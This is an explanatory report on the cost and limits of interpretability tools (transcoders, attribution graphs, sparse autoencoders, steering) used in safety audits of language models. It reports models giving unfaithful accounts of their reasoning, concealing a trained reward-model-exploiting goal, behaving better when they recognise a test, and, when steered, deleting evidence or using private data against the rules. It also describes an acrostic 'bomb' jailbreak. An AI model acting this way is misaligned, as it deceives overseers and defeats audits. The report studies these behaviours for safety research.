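Another graph showed Haiku choosing a rhyme in advance. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always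 plan or because the CLT lacked the relevant latents.

The cases about reasoning are more relevant to safety. Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead contained two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Haiku had described how people add, which it presumably learned from text.

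In a harder problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine directly. Its written working gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. When the suggested answer was different, Haiku changed its working to match. When Lindsey and colleagues ran the same test on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Haiku calculated the root correctly whatever the user suggested.

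In a third case, researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and the model also learned to keep this goal secret. Using a separate CLT with 10 million latents, Lindsey and colleagues found a latent for these flaws that was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but on only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. One flaw was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the latents related to the flaws cut the probability of that verse from about 48% to 12%.

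In the last two cases the researchers had a good idea of what to look for, which an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't have.

### Where the graphs fail

The graph can't explain attention patterns, because the method holds them fixed. When Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)". It didn't show how the model had picked 1945, because that happened in the attention blocks. More latents wouldn't help, since a CLT replaces only the MLP blocks. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns through pairs of latents and add them to the graph. This takes more compute, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of latents.

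The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs and no readable meaning. When a user asked Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal. A wider CLT should reduce such errors on ordinary text, but this prompt was unlike most training text, so adding unusual text to the training data might help more.

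Sometimes an inactive latent helps explain a model's output, but the graph shows only active ones. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default. Familiar names suppress them, and when the model makes up an answer, the explanation may be that these latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an invented one, which requires guessing in advance what to compare.

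Feature splitting affects CLTs too. Twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" had no active latent in common, and the latents became more specific as the CLT grew. Larger CLTs matched the model's outputs more often and had more interpretable latents, but they were no better, and possibly slightly worse, at reproducing how the model responds to a disturbance. After one layer, the direction of the CLT's response still matched the model's fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew quickly over later layers.

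A CLT can also reproduce a model's output while misrepresenting how the model computed it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers. The CLT reduced this to a few Copenhagen latents in the first layer that wrote directly to all the later ones. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it is misleading if the model really does use the multi-layer interaction. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, because a latent that writes directly to a later layer can remove the need for another latent to activate in between.

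### Work on other models

Since then, much of the published work has used open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for building attribution graphs, and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for them. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have jointly replicated and extended the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training CLTs. With Gemma Scope 2, researchers can build graphs for a model of 27 billion parameters, but only with per-layer transcoders.

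*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to models that process images as well as text. It again used per-layer transcoders and relied on experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed grouping nodes automatically to reduce the human labour.

Some of the training compute may go to rediscovering neurons the model already has. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". But Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat a model's own neurons on interpretability and on matching the model's output, even after they removed the neurons' weaker activations.

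### The price of a full set for a frontier model

Kimi K2 can again stand in for a frontier model. Across its 61 layers, each CLT latent needs 32 vectors on average, compared with two for an ordinary transcoder. The table gives the compute, including running K2 once over the training text, as a share of K2's pretraining compute. The last row uses the size and training data of Haiku's CLT.

| Set | Latents in total | Tokens | Without sparse kernels | With sparse kernels | Memory for weights |
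|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, 1 million per layer | 61 million | 3 billion | 0.5% | 0.09% | 14 TB |
| CLT, 1 million per layer | 61 million | 3 billion | 8% | 0.09% | 220 TB |
| CLT, same size as Haiku's | 30 million | 16 billion | 22% | 0.3% | 110 TB |

If sparse kernels work well at this scale, a CLT needs little more arithmetic than separate transcoders, and memory becomes the main obstacle. The Haiku-sized CLT would take about 19,000 GPU-hours at the speed of Goodfire's activation collection, or $39,000 to $58,000, but it would need about 1,400 GPUs with 80 GB each just to hold its weights during training. Without sparse kernels, at the GPU efficiency Anthropic assumed for Gemma, it would take about 370,000 H100 hours, or $0.7 million to $1.1 million. The true figure is probably between these estimates, because Ameisen and colleagues expect communication between GPUs to become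 the bottleneck once sparse kernels remove most of the arithmetic.

A company that trains frontier models can afford any of these, but none would be a complete set. Thirty million latents over 61 layers is about half a million per layer, and K2 may well need more latents than Haiku to reach the same error. A CLT with a billion live latents in every layer would take at least as much compute as separate dictionaries of that width, which is at best 77 times K2's pretraining compute.

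Once a CLT exists, graphs of short texts are cheap. With 235 active latents per token, a 100-token prompt needs about 23,500 backward passes. Even if each pass covered the whole text and the whole model, this would take about 0.4 GPU-hours on K2, or roughly a dollar. A longer text needs more passes, and each pass covers more tokens, so the cost grows with the square of the text's length. For 10,000 tokens of written reasoning, the upper bound for a full graph is $7,500 to $11,000. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute edges only for the most influential nodes, which would make graphs of long texts much cheaper.

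Cheap compute would therefore let researchers take thousands of real answers, build graphs for the steps that matter most, and count how often the stated reasoning matches the computation. They could also build graphs for successful jailbreaks. In one that worked on Haiku, the prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. The graph suggested that the model assembled the letters separately and represented a request to make a bomb only after it had begun to answer. Activating a latent for bomb-making earlier could make the model refuse at once. A large collection of such graphs might show which failures have a common cause.

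Searching for hidden goals might not need graphs at first. The latent for reward-model flaws stood out because it was active in every conversation and almost never elsewhere. Finding similar latents only requires running the model and the CLT on many texts, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest doing this to find a model's most ingrained characteristics. They also warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so an audit that found nothing would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

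## Finding, labelling and intervening on features

A newly trained dictionary is a long list of unlabelled directions. To use it, an auditor has to work out what the latents respond to, then change some of them while the model runs and see what happens. Writing labels for tens of millions of latents can cost as little as about $15,000, though checking the labels can cost far more. Testing latents one at a time on a page of text takes a manageable amount of compute, but testing them in pairs could take as much as training the model did.

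### Labelling latents with a language model

People can label hundreds of latents by hand, but not millions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline that hands the work to a language model, as OpenAI researchers had done for neurons. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
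2. Show Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and score the description by how well the model can tell which passages activate the latent.

For example, one latent activated on "return", "retreat" and "circle back". The pipeline described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

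Labelling a latent from the passages that activate it most strongly produces a narrow label that misses weaker cases, while using passages from the whole range of activations can produce a label too broad to be useful. The prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also includes ten documents that don't activate the latent, to show the labelling model what the label should exclude.

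Finding examples of rare latents takes more text. In a dictionary with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, partly because the passages were shorter than those used in training. Finding 40 examples of a latent that is active once in 12 million tokens takes about 480 million tokens. Processing that much text with a 34-million-latent dictionary on Kimi K2 would take about 650 GPU-hours, or $1,300 to $1,900, and the dictionary's encoder would use most of the compute. The same run would also collect examples for every other latent.

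Researchers can also label latents without a language model. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most strongly. One pass over 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text labelled 99% of 131,072 latents in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This probably works well for a latent that responds to a particular word, but five tokens would reveal little about a latent for sudden betrayal.

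### The bill for 34 million latents

Scoring the labels takes much more compute than writing them. In the original method, simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how active the latent is on every token of a passage. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In detection, the model only decides whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the label and the passages into lists of numbers, and the test measures how similar they are.

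The table shows their published prices multiplied by 34 million, the number of features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Each label is scored on 100 passages.

| Scoring method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (400-million-parameter model) | $17,000 | – | 0.32 |
| Detection | $200,000 | $1.9 million | 0.59 |
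| Fuzzing | $230,000 | $2.1 million | 0.69 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $1.2 million | $10.7 million | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | $6.4 million | $74 million | – |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than simulation scores did, and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much. The comparison with human judgments covered only 81 latents, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.60 may be due to chance.

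Writing labels for 34 million latents would add only $6,800 at Paulo and colleagues' figure of $200 per million. That figure looks too low, because the 40 passages for each latent come to 1,280 tokens, and reading those alone would cost about $440 per million latents at the token price implied by their scoring costs. Even at that rate, the labels would cost only about $15,000.

Actual spending can be higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 latents and reported spending about $50, $45 of it on scoring. At nine cents per latent, 34 million latents would cost about $3.1 million.

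### Why precision is expensive to check

A label has low recall if it misses texts that activate the latent, and low precision if it fits texts that don't. Recall is easy to check because the pipeline has already collected activating passages, and the only remaining step is to count how many fit the label. Checking precision requires searching the rest of the corpus for passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

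Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" fits every passage that activates the feature, so it scored highly on a method that mostly measures recall. But the label also fits many passages that do not activate it. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) tests on equal numbers of activating and silent passages, which can make a label look more precise than it is. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages plus 1% of the others. On 100 activating and 100 silent passages, the label would make about one mistake, for a precision of 99%. In a million ordinary passages, it would fit the 100 that activate the latent and about 10,000 that don't, for a precision of about 1%.

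Being 95% confident that this label has a precision of at least 50% would require checking about 30,000 random silent passages and finding none that fit. At the price of detection with Llama, this would cost about $1.80 per latent, or $60 million for 34 million latents. Looking for silent passages that nearly fit the label, such as other uses of "stop", would be much cheaper. Passage embeddings could help find them, and the same set could be reused for every latent.

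Gao and colleagues instead labelled each latent with a set of short word patterns with wildcards, which takes less compute. For each activating text, an algorithm finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then checks which tokens it can replace without losing the activation. Matching these patterns against large amounts of text takes almost no compute, so precision is easy to measure, but the patterns can't describe anything abstract.

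Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations for each of several latents. Strong activations fitted the label well, but weak ones often didn't. The researchers had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent is active on text that fits its label. That reliability matters more to an auditor, because a test restricted to texts that activate the latent can't detect absorption.

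### Finding latents without labelling them all

An auditor looking for a particular concept doesn't need 34 million labels. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by giving the model a prompt about the concept and looking at the most active latents. The most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

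Many of the most active latents on a prompt represent grammar or punctuation. To filter these out, Templeton and colleagues used several prompts about a concept and several about something else, and kept the latents that were active on all of the first set and none of the second. For unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier on the latents active in secure and vulnerable programs. They also looked at latents with directions close to that of a latent they had already found.

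After such a search, labelling and scoring 1,000 candidates would cost less than $10 with Llama, or about $90 at the nine-cent rate. A full set of labels is more useful when the auditor doesn't know what to look for and wants to read through every latent active in a suspicious conversation. Even then, labelling only those latents is enough.

### Ablation and attribution

A good label describes when a latent is active, but the model might not use the latent. Ablation tests this by setting the latent to zero at one token and running the rest of the model to see how the output changes.

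In the French guidebook example, the activation was (4, 1, 1, 1), and the French latent had strength 2 and direction (½, ½, ½, ½). Ablating this latent subtracts (1, 1, 1, 1), leaving (3, 0, 0, 0). The part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct is kept, so the only change is the removal of the French latent.

Each ablation takes a separate forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the text. Attribution estimates the effects of all the ablations at once. It starts with a number that describes the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. A forward pass and a backward pass then give the gradient *g* of this number at each token, which shows how it would respond to a small change in the activation. For latent *i*, with strength *f<sub>i</sub>* and direction *d<sub>i</sub>*,

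$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

If a latent has strength 3 and *g* · *d<sub>i</sub>* is 0.2, its attribution is 0.6, so ablating it should lower the difference between the two scores by about 0.6.

Templeton and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They measured the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Albany". They also ablated every active latent to compare the estimates with the actual effects.

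Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest ablation effect, compared with only three of the ten most active latents. The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California latent the 97th, so someone reading down the list of active latents would probably have missed both.

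Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.8 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation strength. This is encouraging, but two prompts are very little evidence, and Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer as the baseline, the top latents were sometimes about trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, the method found only latents close to the input or output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened at other layers.

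Attribution fails when the output doesn't respond in proportion to a latent. Suppose the score difference is the sum of two latents' strengths but can't exceed 4, and each latent has strength 3. The sum is 6, so a small change in either latent doesn't change the score difference, and both attributions are zero. Ablating either one lowers the score difference from 4 to 3, an effect of 1. Ablating both lowers it to 0, an effect of 4, which is twice the sum of the two single effects.

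### Testing every latent and every pair

In principle, with enough compute, researchers could measure the effect of every active latent by ablation instead of estimating it. With 300 active latents per token, a 1,000-token prompt has 300,000 latent activations to ablate at a single layer. To find latents that compensate for each other, as in the example above, researchers would also have to ablate about 45 billion pairs.

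One forward pass of Kimi K2 over 1,000 tokens takes about 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP. Attribution also needs a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as the forward pass because it doesn't compute gradients for the model's weights.

| Test on one prompt, one layer | Passes | FLOP | Share of K2's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution for every latent | 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000000004% |
| Ablating every latent | 300,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0006% |
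| Ablating every pair | 45 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 97% |

At the speed of Goodfire's activation collection, the single ablations would take about 48 GPU-hours and cost $95 to $145. The pairs would take 7.1 million GPU-hours and cost $14 million to $21 million.

Caching the results of earlier passes would reduce this compute. An ablation can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens, since each token draws only on the ones before it. On average, a single ablation at a middle layer therefore requires rerunning only half the tokens through half the layers, which cuts the compute by a factor of four.

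The saving for pairs is slightly larger. One can ablate the first latent, store the result, and rerun only the tokens from the second latent onwards. On average, this means running a third of the tokens through half the layers, which cuts the compute by a factor of six. The pairs would still take about 16% of K2's pretraining compute, or $2.4 million to $3.6 million, for one page of text. Without caching, testing pairs across all 61 layers would take about 3,600 times the pretraining compute.

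A text ten times as long has ten times as many latents to ablate, and each forward pass covers ten times as many tokens, so ablating the latents one at a time takes 100 times the compute. Ablating every pair takes 1,000 times the compute, because there are about 100 times as many pairs.

Testing every pair would probably be wasteful anyway, because most pairs of latents on a page are unrelated. A better approach is to use attribution to pick the 100 most important latents, then ablate each one and each of their 4,950 pairs. Without caching, this takes less than one GPU-hour on K2, or about $2. Attribution would miss latents like the two in the capped example, so it makes sense to spend some of the savings on ablating latents with low attributions. Even ablating all 300,000 latents on each of 1,000 prompts would cost only $24,000 to $36,000 with caching.

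### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or by holding a latent at a chosen strength. With an SAE, holding latent *i* at strength α changes the activation *x* to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i$$

Ablation sets α to zero. Holding the French latent at 10 would add 8 × (½, ½, ½, ½) to the guidebook activation, making it (8, 5, 5, 5).

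This takes almost no extra compute. In an SAE that uses ReLU or JumpReLU, the strength of one latent doesn't depend on the others, so it can be computed without running the whole dictionary. On K2, the change adds about 30,000 FLOP per token to the 65 billion that the model already uses.

When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for code errors made the model report an error in a correct program. Setting the same latent to a strongly negative value made the model predict the output of a faulty program as if the bug weren't there.

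The researchers usually had to set a latent outside its normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related latents are normally active together, and they were changing only one. The right strength varied between latents, typically from −10 to 10 times the normal maximum. At extremes such as 100 times, the model produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. Researchers therefore have to search for the right strength for each latent, and a result at ten times the normal maximum may not show what the latent does in ordinary use.

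Goodfire used its dictionary for a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to steer the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), turning latents up or down as the model wrote. Goodfire points out that a prompt generally changes the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Steering could therefore let researchers test whether a change in the reasoning also changes the answer. Goodfire showed examples but didn't report success rates, side effects or a comparison with prompting.

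### Why agent tasks cost more

The estimates for ablation assume a fixed text. To find out whether a latent makes an agent more likely to delete files or deceive a user, researchers have to rerun the task while steering that latent. The model then has to generate new text, which is much slower than processing existing text. Its actions also change what happens next, so its tools and the simulated environment have to run again.

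Each setting needs many runs because the model's output is partly random. Reliably telling a 10% rate of misbehaviour from a 15% rate takes about 700 runs per setting. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used 20 responses at each of 20 steering strengths, or 400 per latent, and each response was a single answer to a short instruction.

Testing one latent with 400 responses, each an agent run of 100,000 tokens, would require generating 40 million tokens. On K2, this would take about 63 GPU-hours, or $130 to $190, assuming generation runs at a tenth of the speed of Goodfire's activation collection. Testing 1,000 latents would cost $130,000 to $190,000, and testing all 34 million would cost billions of dollars.

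Researchers can save most of this compute if they know which moment matters. If the agent makes its decision in the last 1,000 tokens, they can store the model's state just before those tokens and generate only the ending under each setting. This wouldn't work for a latent that gradually changes the agent's plans over the whole task.

### Side effects and simpler methods

Steering can change more than the researcher intended. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL, a small, older model. They measured how often the output contained words related to the target concept and how much steering damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text.

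For anger, the earlier method subtracted the activation on "Calm" from the activation on "Anger". The dictionary's most active latent on "Anger" clearly represented anger, and adding it alone gave a better tradeoff than the original vector. For weddings, a vector built from hand-picked interpretable latents was much worse than the original. The dictionary still helped, because it showed that the original vector contained latents for blank spaces, and removing them improved the vector.

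Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison on Sonnet, with seven latents that they knew could steer the model. For each latent, they built a competing vector from the one or two pairs of examples that would be enough to find it. These vectors worked about as well as the latents in two cases, but in the other five only the latent steered the model usefully. The comparison favours the latents, because the team had chosen ones that worked and because a vector built from one or two pairs picks up many irrelevant details.

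*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave the simpler methods more data. It tested steering on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which a language model had written to express the concept. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept cost less than a cent.

A language model then rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that mentions the concept in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores zero.

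Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, did best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. They also did worse than difference-in-means at detecting concepts in text. Among the methods that change activations, only Wu and colleagues' own, ReFT-r1, was competitive with prompting and finetuning. It learns one direction per concept from the labelled examples.

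Wu and colleagues say that several studies found a tradeoff between controlling a model and preserving its capabilities, for SAEs and for other steering methods. One was a 2024 evaluation by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. As an exception, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs gave the best available tradeoff for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code.

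Some of the poor results on AxBench may come from the labels. AxBench took its concepts from automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. These labels describe the text that activates a latent, which may differ from the text the latent makes the model write. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it.

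To find such cases, they compared text generated with and without the intervention and measured how much the steered text helped a language model guess the label. On this test, latents with poor ordinary labels did slightly better on average than latents with good ones. Someone choosing latents to steer with should therefore look at how they change the output as well as what activates them.

In a partial rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to users' tags, such as "baseball", on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering with these latents worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, but worse than prompting.

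This shows that some latents in a dictionary steer well, but not that a typical one does. It also required labelled data, which one could use for difference-in-means without a dictionary.

The benchmark shows that most people who want a chatbot to talk about baseball should use a prompt. But prompting can't show an auditor whether a concept the model already represents is causing its behaviour, because a prompt adds new text for the model to respond to. Difference-in-means can test a concept the auditor has thought of, probably better than an SAE can, but an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to test.

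## What feature experiments have found in safety audits

In published safety audits, SAEs have been better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. OpenAI used one to find a latent behind a broad kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and Anthropic used one to discover that Claude Sonnet 4.5 increasingly represented its safety tests as fake. Both companies then needed steering experiments to test whether the latents affected behaviour. For later models, Anthropic steered evaluation awareness with simpler vectors that don't require an SAE.

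### A hidden objective planted on purpose

It is hard to judge an auditing method on an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find. In 2025 Anthropic addressed this with an auditing game. Researchers trained a model with the secret goal of exploiting reward models, and four teams investigated it without knowing the goal. Lindsey and colleagues also studied the same model, using a cross-layer transcoder.

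The model first learned about flaws in reward models from documents describing them, and was then rewarded for exploiting some of them. It later exploited other flaws that it had only read about. Three of the four teams found the objective, using a mixture of SAEs, prompts designed to make the model misbehave, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

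The game doesn't show that an SAE was necessary, because the three successful teams also had the training data and could have found the documents about reward models by searching it. A better test would give one team the SAE without the data and another the data without the SAE. The result would matter to outside auditors, who rarely see a company's training data.

*AuditBench* (2026) turned the game into a benchmark. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour appears in four models, which combine two ways of instilling it with two levels of training against revealing it. An AI agent questions each model, with a different set of tools each time, and then guesses the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that automate the questioning and don't look inside the model.

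That result is discouraging for SAEs, but it applies to behaviours that show up in conversation. Questioning is much less likely to reveal a backdoor with a trigger nobody would guess. The agent may also have been bad at using the other tools, in which case a better agent could change the ranking.

### A latent for a toxic character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as incorrect health advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI investigated what changes inside the model using an SAE with 2 million latents, trained on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model (the version before assistant training).

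To rank the latents, the researchers first selected those whose activity had increased most after the bad fine-tuning. Then they steered the model with each of these, sampled many answers, and had another language model grade the answers for misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), latent #10 was the best at steering the original model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate it most strongly contain quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, it activates most on those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers also read what the model wrote when they activated the latent artificially. From this evidence, they concluded that it represents a character with consistent traits, and named it the "toxic persona" latent.

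OpenAI also looked at the latents whose activity fell most after the bad fine-tuning. Several represented a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contributed to good behaviour. So the fine-tuning seems to have weakened this character as well as strengthening another. In May 2025, participants in a research programme at Anthropic were studying the same question with SAEs for two open models, and also found latents that became more active in misaligned versions.

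A latent like this could serve as an early warning during fine-tuning. The OpenAI team varied the share of incorrect answers in the training data. With only 5% incorrect data, the toxic persona latent became more active, although their behavioural test still showed no misalignment. This is probably the study's most useful result, because checking one latent takes almost no compute. But the researchers knew which latent to watch because they had already seen models go wrong in this way. A different kind of misalignment might not involve this latent.

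### Tracing bad answers back to latents

Comparing two models has drawbacks as a way of finding causes. It requires a well-behaved version of the same model, and the latents that change most don't have to be the ones that matter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead compared bad and acceptable answers from one model to the same prompt. They used attribution to estimate how much each latent had contributed to each answer:

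$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((x-\bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is the earlier attribution formula with two changes. The gradient *g* is now the gradient of the loss on the answer, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. In place of the latent's strength, the formula uses how far the activation *x* exceeds its average over many prompts, *x̄*, along the latent's direction. They averaged each answer's score over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's.

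Suppose the activation has a component of 5 along a latent's direction, compared with an average of 1, and *g* · *d<sub>i</sub>* is −0.1 for the bad answer and −0.02 for the acceptable one. The scores are 0.4 and 0.08, so the difference is 0.32, which means the latent favoured the bad answer.

The first experiment used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of answers. The second used a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, with 148 pairs. In each case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution and steered with each one separately, suppressing it in the misbehaving model and activating it in a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. They compared these latents with the 100 whose activity differed most between the two models. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed behaviour,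 and their average effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first in both experiments. Activating it increased misalignment by 53% in one and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the other. On ordinary web text, it responds most strongly to long political arguments, but steering with it makes the model write aggressive, inflammatory text. An auditor who saw only a label based on that web text would probably have ignored it.

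It is less clear that this latent explains the original misbehaviour. If activating a latent makes a model use violent rhetoric, a grader will call the answers misaligned even if the fine-tuned model misbehaved for a different reason. Suppressing a latent in the misbehaving model is better evidence, because it tests whether the bad behaviour depends on that latent. The method also needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it can only help explain problems that someone has already noticed.

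### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tests that look like tests

Companies publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. Much of the audit concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse in real use.

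Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for latents that had become more active in safety tests by the end of training. Four of the latents that stood out responded to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. Each had one of the ten largest increases in activity on at least one test of misaligned behaviour. The latents' ID numbers go up to 1,016,802, so the SAE probably has at least a million latents.

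Anthropic next tested whether these representations made the model behave better by steering against 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE latents, including the four above. The other four were contrastive vectors, made by subtracting the model's activation on one prompt from its activation on another. In one pair, for example, one prompt described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real.

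Most of the tests were honeypots, invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company that has been improperly sharing material with students, and a maintenance window gives it the chance to delete the evidence unnoticed. The table gives the results of three tests. "Mentions a test" is how often the unsteered model wrote that it might be being tested.

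| Test | Mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the synthetic honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but only some of these interventions led to misaligned actions. In the scenario about the company's files, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and never mentioned a test. When the researchers steered against a contrastive vector for being tested, the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that the model can recognise a test and behave better because of it without mentioning the test.

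In longer automated audits, an AI auditor conversed with the model using 50 sets of instructions. Suppressing the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one case, the model trained a classifier on private user data after acknowledging that the rules forbade it. Mostly, the steered model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. None of the steered versions scored worse than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

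### How strong the evidence is

Any large disturbance might make a model misbehave, so Anthropic also steered against ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. On the honeypots, steering against the random latents reduced mentions of a test less than steering against the chosen ones, and it caused no misaligned actions. This is useful evidence, but ten is a small sample. If a fifth of all latents could cause misaligned actions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 11% of the time. The contrastive vectors also had different strengths from the SAE latents, so the random latents weren't a matched control for them.

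The small sample limits the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4. A rate of 9% on 100 scenarios is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 16%, so this test can't show whether the steered model was better or worse than one at 11%. The larger gap on research sabotage is more convincing.

Anthropic considered other explanations for the effect of steering. A direction might mix evaluation awareness with good behaviour, in which case subtracting it would remove both. The researchers thought this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to ethical behaviour. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the files, it did not discuss the decision, whereas an unsteered model that misbehaves in these scenarios usually does.

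To see whether the latents matter without steering, the researchers had an earlier version of the model respond ten times to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some of the model's good behaviour, but not most of the variation from one response to the next.

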